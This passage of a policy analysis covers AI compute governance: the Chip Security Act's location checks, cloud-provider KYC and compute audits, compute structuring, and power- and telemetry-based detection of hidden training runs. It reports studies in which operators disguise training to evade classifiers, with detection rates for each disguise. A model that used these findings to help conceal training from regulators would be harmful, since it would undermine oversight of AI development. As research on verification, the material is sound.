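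Huizenga's text would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-center chips that somebody exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another country that the Secretary names. Several kinds would qualify:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories;
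- periodic confirmation that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of them or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable;
- ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that the Secretary finds can show with "significant confidence" that no illegal diversion has taken place.

The Secretary could require different methods for different regions and companies, and could keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

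The Act would therefore not necessarily lead to ping-based tracking, because a company might satisfy it with audits, and those might not be very good. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones, which could give an owner time to prepare. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the criticism is sound, and Huizenga's text also uses the word "periodic".

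Rehman also shows that the main deadline grew from 180 days in the original bill to a year in the committee's version. The committee would have required companies to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of prohibited countries, but under Huizenga's June text, the final rule "may include" such a duty. Without it, a company could know which chips failed the check and not tell BIS.

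The Act is close to passing. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defense bill on 8 December 2026. The bill includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. As of 9 December, it still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Negotiators may have changed Huizenga's wording. If the one-year deadline remains in the bill, exporters may not face the requirement until December 2027.

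### Objections from industry

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him otherwise in private. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the account rests on Foster's memory. But Nvidia has since required some of its customers to use location software, and it is hard to see how the basic technique could be infeasible. It is less clear whether the technique can withstand a serious attempt to defeat it.

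Nvidia also objects on security grounds. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company as wanting "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. The group, which supports the bill, replies that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". That claim is too strong, because the provision in Huizenga's text is not a ban. It says that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (a feature that disables a chip outside an approved area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks.

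Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking would create new vulnerabilities and impose major costs on trusted American firms. He prefers better customer vetting, closer oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud services. These would address some problems that location checks cannot, but the Super Micro defendants allegedly deceived the people whose job was to vet the sale. A reply from the chip itself would at least be evidence not written by the buyer.

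Some industry groups also fear that the bill would put off foreign customers, but other companies disputed this in a June 2026 letter, according to the news report *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that honest owners could use location checks to prove cheaply that they still have their chips, which might spare some countries from stricter controls. This suggestion has become more relevant since BIS added its licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. However, O'Gara and colleagues caution that governments might need extremely high confidence before they relaxed existing controls.

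### The right building and the wrong customer

None of these checks would reveal the change of tenant described earlier, in which a Chinese developer takes over all 1,000 H100s in Malaysia. The serial numbers would still match, and the chips would still respond to the Singapore landmark within 6 milliseconds, because the landmark measures the distance to the chip, not the customer.

Huizenga's text has a similar gap. It requires the Commerce Department to study how to detect whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the mechanism it then mandates only has to detect diversion. When Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds, it also announced a plan to implement BIS's new remote access rules, which require information about the customers who log in.

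## What cloud providers can know about their customers

A company that rents out chips has to know whom to bill and for how much, so it keeps records of both whether or not a government asks for them. These records are relevant to questions that a location check leaves unanswered.

### Records that providers already keep

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) worked out what data providers collect, using interviews and the privacy policies of large and small companies. The table summarizes their findings.

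| Type of record | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |
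| Measurements inside each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and some charge for it.

Billing records are hard for a customer to falsify because the provider assigns the machines. It knows, for example, that it gave a customer 500 servers in June. Names and addresses come from the customer, so a provider usually has better evidence of how much computing it sold than of who bought it.

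### What an invoice shows about computing

Suppose a provider bills a customer for 4,000 H100s reserved for 60 days. That is 5.76 million chip-hours, or $11.5 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so the most that the chips could have done is

4,000 × 989 trillion × 5,184,000 ≈ 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is the upper bound for 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation the figure would be about 8.2 × 10²⁴.

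The invoice is enough to rule out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on these chips in this period. Even with 8-bit numbers, which double the peak rate, the customer could have performed at most 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the invoice doesn't show whether the customer passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have required an average utilisation of about 49 percent with 16-bit numbers, which is high but possible, or 24 percent with 8-bit numbers.

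To narrow this down, the provider needs to measure how busy the chips were. Heim and colleagues suggest using counters built into the chips, memory traffic, or power consumption, although power doesn't rise in exact proportion to the work done. Even a perfect measurement would give only the customer's total computation, not the size of any one model. The 4,000 chips might have trained one large model or dozens of small ones, or spent the two months answering questions from the public.

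Outsiders can make the same estimate if they learn the size of a contract. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia. If each chip is a little over twice as fast as an H100, together they could perform roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. Tan considers 2,300 chips enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. That seems right for the very largest models, but the chips could train a model above the EU's threshold within a few months.

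### Providers as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Governments already make banks keep records, check their customers' identities and refuse some transactions. Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers play similar roles, but only for the few customers that use enough computing to develop or run the most advanced models.

As a record keeper, a provider would store data on each large customer's usage and hand it over when the law required it. As a verifier, it would compare those records with what the customer had declared. For example, if a developer claimed to have trained several small models that didn't need to be reported, the provider could check whether its usage matched that claim. As an enforcer, it could reduce a customer's access or cut it off. The proposal would also have providers help protect their customers' models from theft.

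Blocking a particular model is much harder than closing an account, because a provider can't normally tell which model a customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data. Tan reports that providers generally say they do not monitor workloads, partly for privacy, though they technically could.

The proposal has influenced researchers more than lawmakers. Avellar and Grunewald use its method of counting computing in one of their audits, described below. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only two included KYC for cloud providers. In 2024, the United States came close to requiring some of the proposed record keeping and verification. BIS's remote-access rule introduced a narrower duty to check customers' ownership in November 2026.

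### The proposed US rule of January 2024

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal combined measures from two executive orders. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the plan to make cloud providers vet foreign users came from Executive Order 13984 of 2021, which addressed cyber risks. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, added reporting on AI training.

According to Heim and colleagues, US providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer through Customer Identification Programs. They would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The government could have ordered a provider to restrict an account, or all customers in a country, after a pattern of malicious cyber activity, but it would not have gained explicit authority to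 stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later.

American developers had to report their own large training runs, so providers' records would have given the government an independent source of information on foreign developers only. Heim and colleagues wanted the scheme to cover domestic developers too.

Heim and Egan supported the 10²⁶ threshold in December 2023 because it excluded existing models but would cover the next generation. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach it, at 34 percent utilisation. That looks too high. At the chip's published 16-bit speed and the same utilisation, about 38,000 would be enough. By either figure, the customer with 4,000 chips would have been far below the threshold.

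Few customers would have triggered a report, but providers would have had to identify all their foreign customers, including those with no interest in AI. Critics argued that this would do little against cyber threats while harming privacy and making US providers less competitive. Heim and Egan suggested a lighter way to watch smaller users: providers would report every six months how much computing they had sold to each region. A sudden rise in small contracts from one country might prompt a closer look.

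The government never put the scheme into practice. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14110 and its reporting threshold were in effect only until January 2025. The identification requirement was based on the older order, so it did not necessarily end with the newer one. But *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, June 2026) still described cloud providers as having "no binding obligation" to verify their customers or share that information with the government. The November rule has since changed this for certain data centers abroad.

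### KYC checks and audits

Because there is no general legal standard, providers largely decide how closely to examine their customers. Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure for a thorough check. They wrote it for companies that export chips, but a cloud provider could follow most of it.

Suppose a new company in Singapore wants to rent the 4,000 H100s. The provider first asks what the chips are for and collects the company's registration number, the names of its directors and major shareholders, and a chart of its owners and subsidiaries. It then checks the names against the government's lists of restricted parties. Commercial software can trace links between companies, but it may miss an owner if its data are old or incomplete. Finally, the provider signs a statement that it has verified the owners and resolved any red flags.

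Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the people behind a company. Such an investigation would be excessive for a customer renting one server, but at $50,000 it would add less than half a percent to the cost of an $11.5 million contract.

Avellar and Grunewald note that an exporter can't use KYC to keep monitoring a customer, but a cloud provider can repeat the check at every renewal. It could then notice that a Chinese developer had bought the Singapore company after the first check.

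In the KYC audit that Avellar and Grunewald propose, an auditor accredited by BIS would confirm that the company had done its due diligence and had not avoided inconvenient information. No accreditation system exists yet. The audit can establish that a company followed the procedure, but the procedure may still have missed the real owner. BIS could also compare the reports it received with its licence and shipping records to find large customers for whom no report existed.

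Neither check measures how much computing a customer received. For that, Avellar and Grunewald propose compute provisioning audits:

1. The provider gathers its records of which chips it assigned to each customer, along with bills and any measurements of use.
2. It calculates each customer's cumulative compute. If it hasn't measured utilisation, it uses a standard assumption or estimates it from power consumption.
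3. It adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the hours it billed.
4. It reports the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

They would limit these audits to heavy users in high-risk countries. The results could be used to enforce a licence condition that capped how much computing a foreign provider sold to certain customers.

The provider does the arithmetic itself, so an auditor would want an independent figure to compare it with, such as the number of installed chips. If the provider in the example owns 10,000 H100s, it has 14.4 million chip-hours to sell in 60 days. The 4,000-chip contract accounts for 5.76 million. If all other contracts, repairs and recorded idle time account for 6 million, then 2.64 million chip-hours are missing, equivalent to about 1,800 chips running for the full 60 days. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as poor records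 of idle machines, or the provider may have left out a customer.

Avellar and Grunewald rate all three methods as medium in effectiveness, meaning that each gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around it. That rating may be too high for KYC checks on a state-linked buyer that can afford a convincing front company. It seems fairer for provisioning audits, because a customer has little influence over the provider's count of its own chips.

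### Resellers, whole machines and companies without a provider

These records are less useful when the provider rents to a reseller instead of directly to the user. If a reseller rents the 4,000 chips and divides them among ten customers, the provider's invoice gives a correct upper bound on what the ten could have used together, but it lists only the reseller's name. To find out who used the chips, the provider or a regulator needs the reseller's customer list, and some of those customers may be resellers too.

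The 2024 proposal would have put foreign resellers under the same identification duty as cloud providers. The November 2026 rule covers indirect access, which gives a provider a reason to demand a reseller's customer list before signing a contract. The contract could also require the reseller to report changes to the list. These measures wouldn't help much if the reseller lied, but the provider could at least refuse to deal with resellers that won't name their customers.

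Other tenants rent bare metal, meaning whole machines on which they install all the software themselves. The provider may then lose access to measurements from inside the machines, but it still knows how many it supplied and for how long, and Heim and colleagues note that it keeps control of the network. The bound of 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore still holds, but the provider will find it harder to tell whether the true figure is close to it.

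In colocation, the customer brings its own servers and pays a landlord for space, electricity and cooling. The bill does not list chip-hours. A landlord that supplies 6 megawatts could infer that the customer has enough power for about 4,000 H100s, at 1.5 kilowatts each, but it might not know which chips are in the racks.

A company that runs its own data center has no provider to check it. Heim and colleagues argue that such a company shouldn't escape oversight by calling its usage internal. They see a similar problem when a developer and its provider are close partners, since both gain if the developer advances quickly and neither has much reason to report the other. They suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections.

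For companies that own their chips, a regulator can use purchase records instead of invoices. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, 15.7 million of which it could trace to the companies that owned them. If a regulator knows how many chips a company owns, it can calculate an upper bound on the company's computing, as it would for rented chips. But a company may own millions of chips, so the bound would often be far above any threshold, and the regulator would learn little about a particular model.

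Executive Order 14110 similarly required owners to report the existence and location of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. A cluster a third of that size could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 90 days, so a developer could have reached the model threshold without owning a reportable cluster.

### Workloads divided among several providers

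A provider's invoice puts an upper bound only on the computing a customer did with that provider. If the customer with 4,000 H100s had the same contract with each of five providers, the combined upper bound would be about 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over the old US threshold, and none of the five would know. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit.

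Heim and colleagues think the limited number of large providers makes structuring difficult, meaning splitting a run among providers to keep each share below a threshold. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer of the next generation would need more than ten suitable providers. But this argument applies only to runs far above the threshold. Two providers would be enough for a run that exceeded it by half.

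A stronger case comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, who first presented their argument in 2025. They propose the following procedure:

1. Providers verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
2. They flag a job as possible training if its total computing, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines exceeds a set level. For total computing, the suggested level is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the old US threshold, so that parts of a larger run do not go unnoticed.
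3. Someone adds up each customer's successive jobs, as well as any simultaneous jobs that exchange a large amount of data.
4. If the combined total or speed is too high, an inspector takes a closer look.

Splitting a training run into successive parts doesn't help the developer under this scheme, because the parts add up to the same total amount of computing. Disguising the work doesn't help much either, because a developer can add misleading activity to a job but can't remove the computing that the training needs.

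The limit on speed is meant to catch a run before it reaches the total. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a developer who stayed below it would need at least three years to train a leading model, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would be about 2,700 H100s at 40 percent utilisation.

The customer with 4,000 chips would therefore face an inspection, as would many other innocent customers. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they expect very few companies to operate at this scale. That expectation may be out of date. Tan describes a deal in which the Chinese company Tencent rents 15,000 B200 chips from a Japanese provider. Contracts for a few thousand chips are now common enough that inspectors could have many customers to inspect.

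Detecting a training run split into simultaneous jobs depends on the jobs exchanging a noticeable amount of data. Machines training one model together must share updates, normally after every step. For a model with 500 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, a full update is 1 terabyte, so each job would send about 100 petabytes over 100,000 steps. In experiments that Seferis and Fist cite, researchers reduced this kind of traffic about 500-fold, which would still leave 200 terabytes. A provider that meters traffic would have a record of the transfers, and a large training job normally has little reason to exchange data with the outside world.

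Those experiments used models of at most a billion parameters and four servers with eight chips each, so it was unclear whether the method would work for the largest models. If developers learn to train the parts almost independently and combine them at the end, there may be too little traffic to detect. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would then fail.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that the newer training methods have already made this kind of division "significantly more feasible" and that work on KYC and monitoring is not keeping pace. Ansari warns that if distributed training continues to scale, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

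More immediately, the procedure needs providers to share information, and they mostly don't. It also starts from a known customer, so if two front companies with the same hidden owner rent chips one after the other, nobody will add up their jobs unless a KYC check connects them. Seferis and Fist make a logical argument and report no experiment, so they give no detection rate to show how often this might happen.

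Providers have good reasons not to exchange customer lists, including competition law. Heim and Egan suggest a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. A provider would learn that a customer close to the threshold was also a heavy user elsewhere, without learning about its competitors' other customers.

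Investigators could also trace a developer's spending. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, would cost roughly $441 million, and that a 10²⁶ run would cost several billion. These estimates are for developers that buy their own hardware. Renting would cost less at the outset, but if a developer rented from five providers, an auditor with access to its accounts could still add up the payments.

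## Recognising AI training from power and telemetry

Some rules, such as the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, apply only to training, but a provider's invoice for 4,000 H100s doesn't show whether the customer used them for training or inference. Workload classification is the attempt to infer what kind of computing a chip is doing from measurements such as power draw, without reading the customer's code or data.

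Earlier tests mostly involved operators who were not trying to hide anything. In 2026 several researchers tested the methods against operators who disguise their training. The laboratory results are good, but nobody has yet shown that the methods work in a commercial data center.

### Why training leaves a physical trace

A chip that trains a language model repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, it runs a batch of text through the model and compares the model's predictions with the real text. In the backward pass, it calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. Then it updates the parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass, so for each token (a word or part of a word):

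inference ≈ 1 unit of computation

training ≈ 1 + 2 = 3 units of computation

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) calls the extra energy used in training a fundamental constraint, because an operator cannot avoid it without giving up the training. Training does use more energy than answering questions for the same number of tokens, but a power meter doesn't count tokens. A chip that processes three times as many tokens to answer questions may use as much energy as one that trains. Total energy is therefore a weak sign of training by itself, and a classifier also has to look for the pattern of the training cycle.

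The parameter update is a distinctive part of that pattern. It involves little arithmetic and a lot of memory traffic, so the chip's power usually dips briefly. When many chips train one model together, power also falls while they exchange results and wait for the slowest chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published estimates in which the cycle repeats about once a second, and the chips compute for 55 to 80 percent of each cycle and draw about 30 percent less power during the rest. A chatbot service has no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

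No single measurement is enough to distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 deliberately difficult configurations of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was in the range typical of training. Processing a long prompt is especially similar to training because the chip processes many tokens at once in both cases.

### Readings from inside the chip

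Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report. These cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction. They recorded them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, a recent data-center chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Almost half the training runs were disguised.

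For each 30-second window, the researchers calculated 166 statistics, including how regularly the power rose and fell. They used a random forest, a program in which hundreds of decision trees vote on the answer, to label each window as AI training or not. It labelled 98.2 percent of windows correctly. The researchers tested it only on runs that were not in its training data, though that data may have included other runs of the same program.

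When Rahman and Tajdari left one chip model out of the training data, the classifier was still more than 99 percent accurate on that model. But classifiers trained on a single consumer chip often misclassified more than half of the windows from data-center chips. A regulator would need training examples from a range of hardware, though perhaps not from every site it monitors.

The disguises came in five rounds. After each round, Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier on the new disguises, and it then detected all of them. The table shows how well it detected disguises that were not in its training data.

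| Round and kind of disguise | Detection after training on ordinary work only | Detection after training on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2. Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3. Making training resemble inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4. Combined methods on one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4. Methods that use several chips | 72–100% | 100% |
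| 5. Methods designed with full knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

In the fifth round, the previous classifier's detection rate fell as low as 6 percent. Retraining on some of the new disguises raised the detection rate for the others to between 43 and 87 percent.

The lowest figure is for disguised low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses little compute to adapt an existing model by adjusting a small set of added parameters. This weakness matters more for a rule against adapting a downloaded model to military use than for a threshold on very large training runs.

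The defender also moved last in every round, so nobody designed new disguises against the final classifier. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that more rounds are needed to learn whether an evader with full knowledge would always win. Their evaders used standard AI software on at most eight chips, and the results assume that nobody can falsify the readings.

An experiment in the same study shows why an outside measurement is useful even if nobody has falsified the chip's own readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power reported by the AI chip with readings from a smart plug at the wall during 49 workloads on a desktop computer. The difference was 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts for some of the disguises, because they kept the computer's main processor busy.

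### Measuring the current to one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 instead of using the chip's own readings, and sampled it ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data, compared with 55 percent for always guessing the most common category.

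The sampling rate turned out to be far higher than necessary. At about 38,000 samples a second, accuracy was still almost 95 percent.

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 traces of training under four disguises. A classifier trained on three of the disguises caught at least 99 percent of the fourth in every case but one. The exception was again a form of LoRA, of which it caught 48 to 88 percent. Adding a rule that detects the brief power dip during a parameter update raised this to at least 98 percent. But they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the detector would do against a new one.

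Disguising the training reduced its speed by 28 to 69 percent on the four models with reported slowdowns, so a 60-day run would take roughly 83 to 195 days. That delay might deter a commercial developer racing competitors, but a government that wanted a secret model might well accept it.

Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that evading their faster sensor is harder than evading the chip's built-in readings, but the comparison is loose because the disguises and the hardware differed. The earlier study's average accuracy on unfamiliar disguises was 92.2 percent, but they mistakenly quote its overall accuracy of 98.2 percent. Their inference traces include only prompt reading and omit a chatbot's main job, generating an answer token by token.

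### Comparing a chip with its declared work

An inspector can check whether a chip is doing what its operator declared, instead of looking for training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of that work, and the monitor raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive time windows differed too much from those recordings.

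The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared inference. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. The monitor raised no false alarms during the less than half an hour of inference, but with so little data the true rate during inference could still be as high as about six an hour.

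The method also depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time, which an inspector would at least notice. Recordings that contained some training were worse, because the monitor could then miss hidden training while raising no alarm during declared work. With recordings from a single session, the monitor flagged 29 percent of ordinary text generation on other days. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions and later test the monitor with known training.

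This approach would suit a weather firm that runs the same few programs all year. A cloud provider with new customers every week would have to declare and record many more programs. The monitor also can't determine what the undeclared work is. When the chip was doing undeclared work unrelated to AI, the alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time.

Kimpson also used the same type of chip to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labelled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4 percent of those windows but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. The recording equipment was set up differently, which may explain some of the failure, but equipment will also vary between data centers. A classifier that is 97 percent accurate in one laboratory may therefore be less accurate in another.

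### The rhythm of a whole data center

Putting one meter on a building's power supply would be much easier than putting a sensor on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues simulated what such a meter would record when a large training run dominated the building's computing, and when inference dominated instead. Both cases included eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs running in the background.

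Their method looks for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of the large run. The rhythm drifts when chips overheat or the network slows down, so the method has to follow it:

1. Divide a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the frame's median.
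3. Find the path through the frames with the highest score. A path gains points for strong variation and loses one point for each step to a neighbouring frequency.
4. Raise an alarm if the score is higher than a threshold that only 1 percent of the inference recordings exceed.

The formula for the score is:

score = (sum of log strengths along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

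With that 1 percent false-alarm rate, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, however much the rhythm drifted. With a simpler test for a fixed frequency, detection fell from 98 percent to 23 percent under moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

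Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at a total of 46 settings, and the method still caught at least 95 percent of recordings at 43 of them. A variant they added later hid 73 percent of five-minute recordings. It did not slow the chips down, but it made the training less efficient. In a test on a language model with 30 million parameters, getting the same result took 93 percent more computing, or 81 percent more after careful tuning. Because the model was so small, the increase for a leading model could be quite different.

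A harmless program with a similar rhythm can also set off an alarm. The researchers simulated regular bursts of inference requests, a repetitive non-AI calculation and an oscillating power controller. Even a more elaborate classifier labelled all three as training. Some data centers also smooth their power draw to protect the electricity grid, which could weaken the signal of real training.

The simulation's model of training uses published measurements, but the researchers designed its model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. The 1 percent false-alarm rate depends on this unchecked model, because they set the alarm threshold using simulated inference.

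### How much computing a power reading leaves unexplained

A rhythm may reveal a large training run but not how much computing it used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much undeclared computing could fit within a given energy reading. This is hard to determine because some operations use far more energy than others. On an A100, an older Nvidia data-center chip, energy use ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the number format.

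Suppose an inspector has confirmed that the declared work uses 16-bit numbers. Its cost is still uncertain, between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the declared work takes up a share *h* of the chip's peak rate, the hidden work can be no greater than the smaller of two limits, both expressed as multiples of that peak:

energy limit = (*h* × peak rate × 1.09 pJ + 41.2 W) ÷ (0.51 pJ × peak rate)

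capacity limit = 2 × (1 − *h*)

The 1.09 picojoules is the uncertainty in the energy per operation of the declared work, and the 41.2 watts is the uncertainty in the power that the chip uses for everything except computing. Hidden work could use as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation. The capacity limit includes a factor of 2 because the A100 can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

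The worst case for the inspector is *h* = 0.42, when the uncertainty about the declared work is about 143 watts. Adding the other 41 watts gives 184 watts, enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations a second. This is 1.16 times the A100's normal 16-bit peak of 312 trillion, and the capacity limit gives the same figure.

That bound is pessimistic because it assumes every uncertainty favours the operator at once. In tests, Kimpson and colleagues hid up to 0.41 of a chip's capacity. The bound falls to 0.34 if inspectors can rerun the declared work on their own chips and observe the operator's clock speed, though no method for observing clock speed is ready for use. It falls to 0.059 with further assumptions about the chip's idle power and the kind of work an operator would hide.

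The 4,000 H100s could perform at most about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days. If the A100 results applied to them, the upper bound on hidden operations from power readings alone would be 2.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold. With all the extra checks and assumptions, the bound would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. These bounds are only illustrative, since nobody has extended the calculation to H100s or to many chips at once.

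*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents tests that show only whether a chip is busy or its memory is full. The tests are meant for inspectors who trust neither the chip nor the computer around it. The inspector sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is also running a language model.

In another test, the inspector stores 60 gigabytes of random data in an H100's memory and later asks for a calculation that uses it. When Monfared and colleagues moved the data to the computer's main memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. Loading a model with 72 billion parameters also pushed some of the data out of the H100's memory and caused a visible delay.

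Filling most of a chip's memory with random data makes sense if the owner has promised to leave the chip unused, but would be a poor way to monitor a working cloud service. The tests do not distinguish training from inference, and Monfared and colleagues do not report false-positive or false-negative rates.

### How many alarms would be correct?

When Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labelled a window as training, it was right 97.4 percent of the time, but about 62 percent of their runs were training. In a data center that mostly serves chatbots, where a smaller share of the work is training, that label would be right much less often.

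It detected 98.9 percent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 windows are training:

| | Training | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 100 | 9,900 |
| Alarms | 99 | 303 |

The share of correct alarms is 99 ÷ (99 + 303), or about 25 percent. The classifier caught only 43 percent of the best-disguised training, which would lower the share to about 12 percent.

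A data center with 1,000 chips produces 2.88 million half-minute windows a day. At these rates, monitoring it would produce about 87,000 false alarms daily. A regulator could raise the alarm threshold, but would then miss more training. It could also use billing records to choose which customers to monitor. If 10 percent of those customers' windows were training, about 78 percent of alarms would be correct.

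Another option is to wait for several alarms in a row. The figures in the table hold if a chip keeps doing the same kind of work, the classifier detects each training window independently, and training again makes up 1 percent of the total.

| Alarms required in a row | Correct if false alarms are independent | Correct if each false alarm has a 50% chance of repeating | Correct if false alarms always repeat |
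|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 91% | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 56% | 24% |

The assumption that errors are independent therefore matters a great deal, and it is probably false. A program that resembles training now will probably still resemble it 30 seconds later, and Rahman and Tajdari's consecutive windows share half of their data. Mistakes may also repeat across chips, since a thousand chips that serve the same model could all trigger the same false alarm. Using a hundred windows instead of one would not have made the classifier that mistook all of Kimpson's prompt reading for training any more reliable.

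Kimpson and colleagues handled repeated observation more carefully in their data-center simulation. They compared each five-minute score with 5,000 scores from simulated inference, and calculated *p*, roughly the share of those scores that were at least as high. They then converted it into a measure of evidence:

*e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*)

The test multiplied the *e* values together as the day went on and raised an alarm once the product passed 1,000. A typical inference window has a *p* of about 0.5 and an *e* of about 0.7, so it shrinks the product. A window that beats all 5,000 scores has an *e* of about 35, and two of those in a row are enough for an alarm. If the windows are independent, the threshold of 1,000 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 0.1 percent. In 2,000 simulated days without the large training run, the test raised three false alarms.

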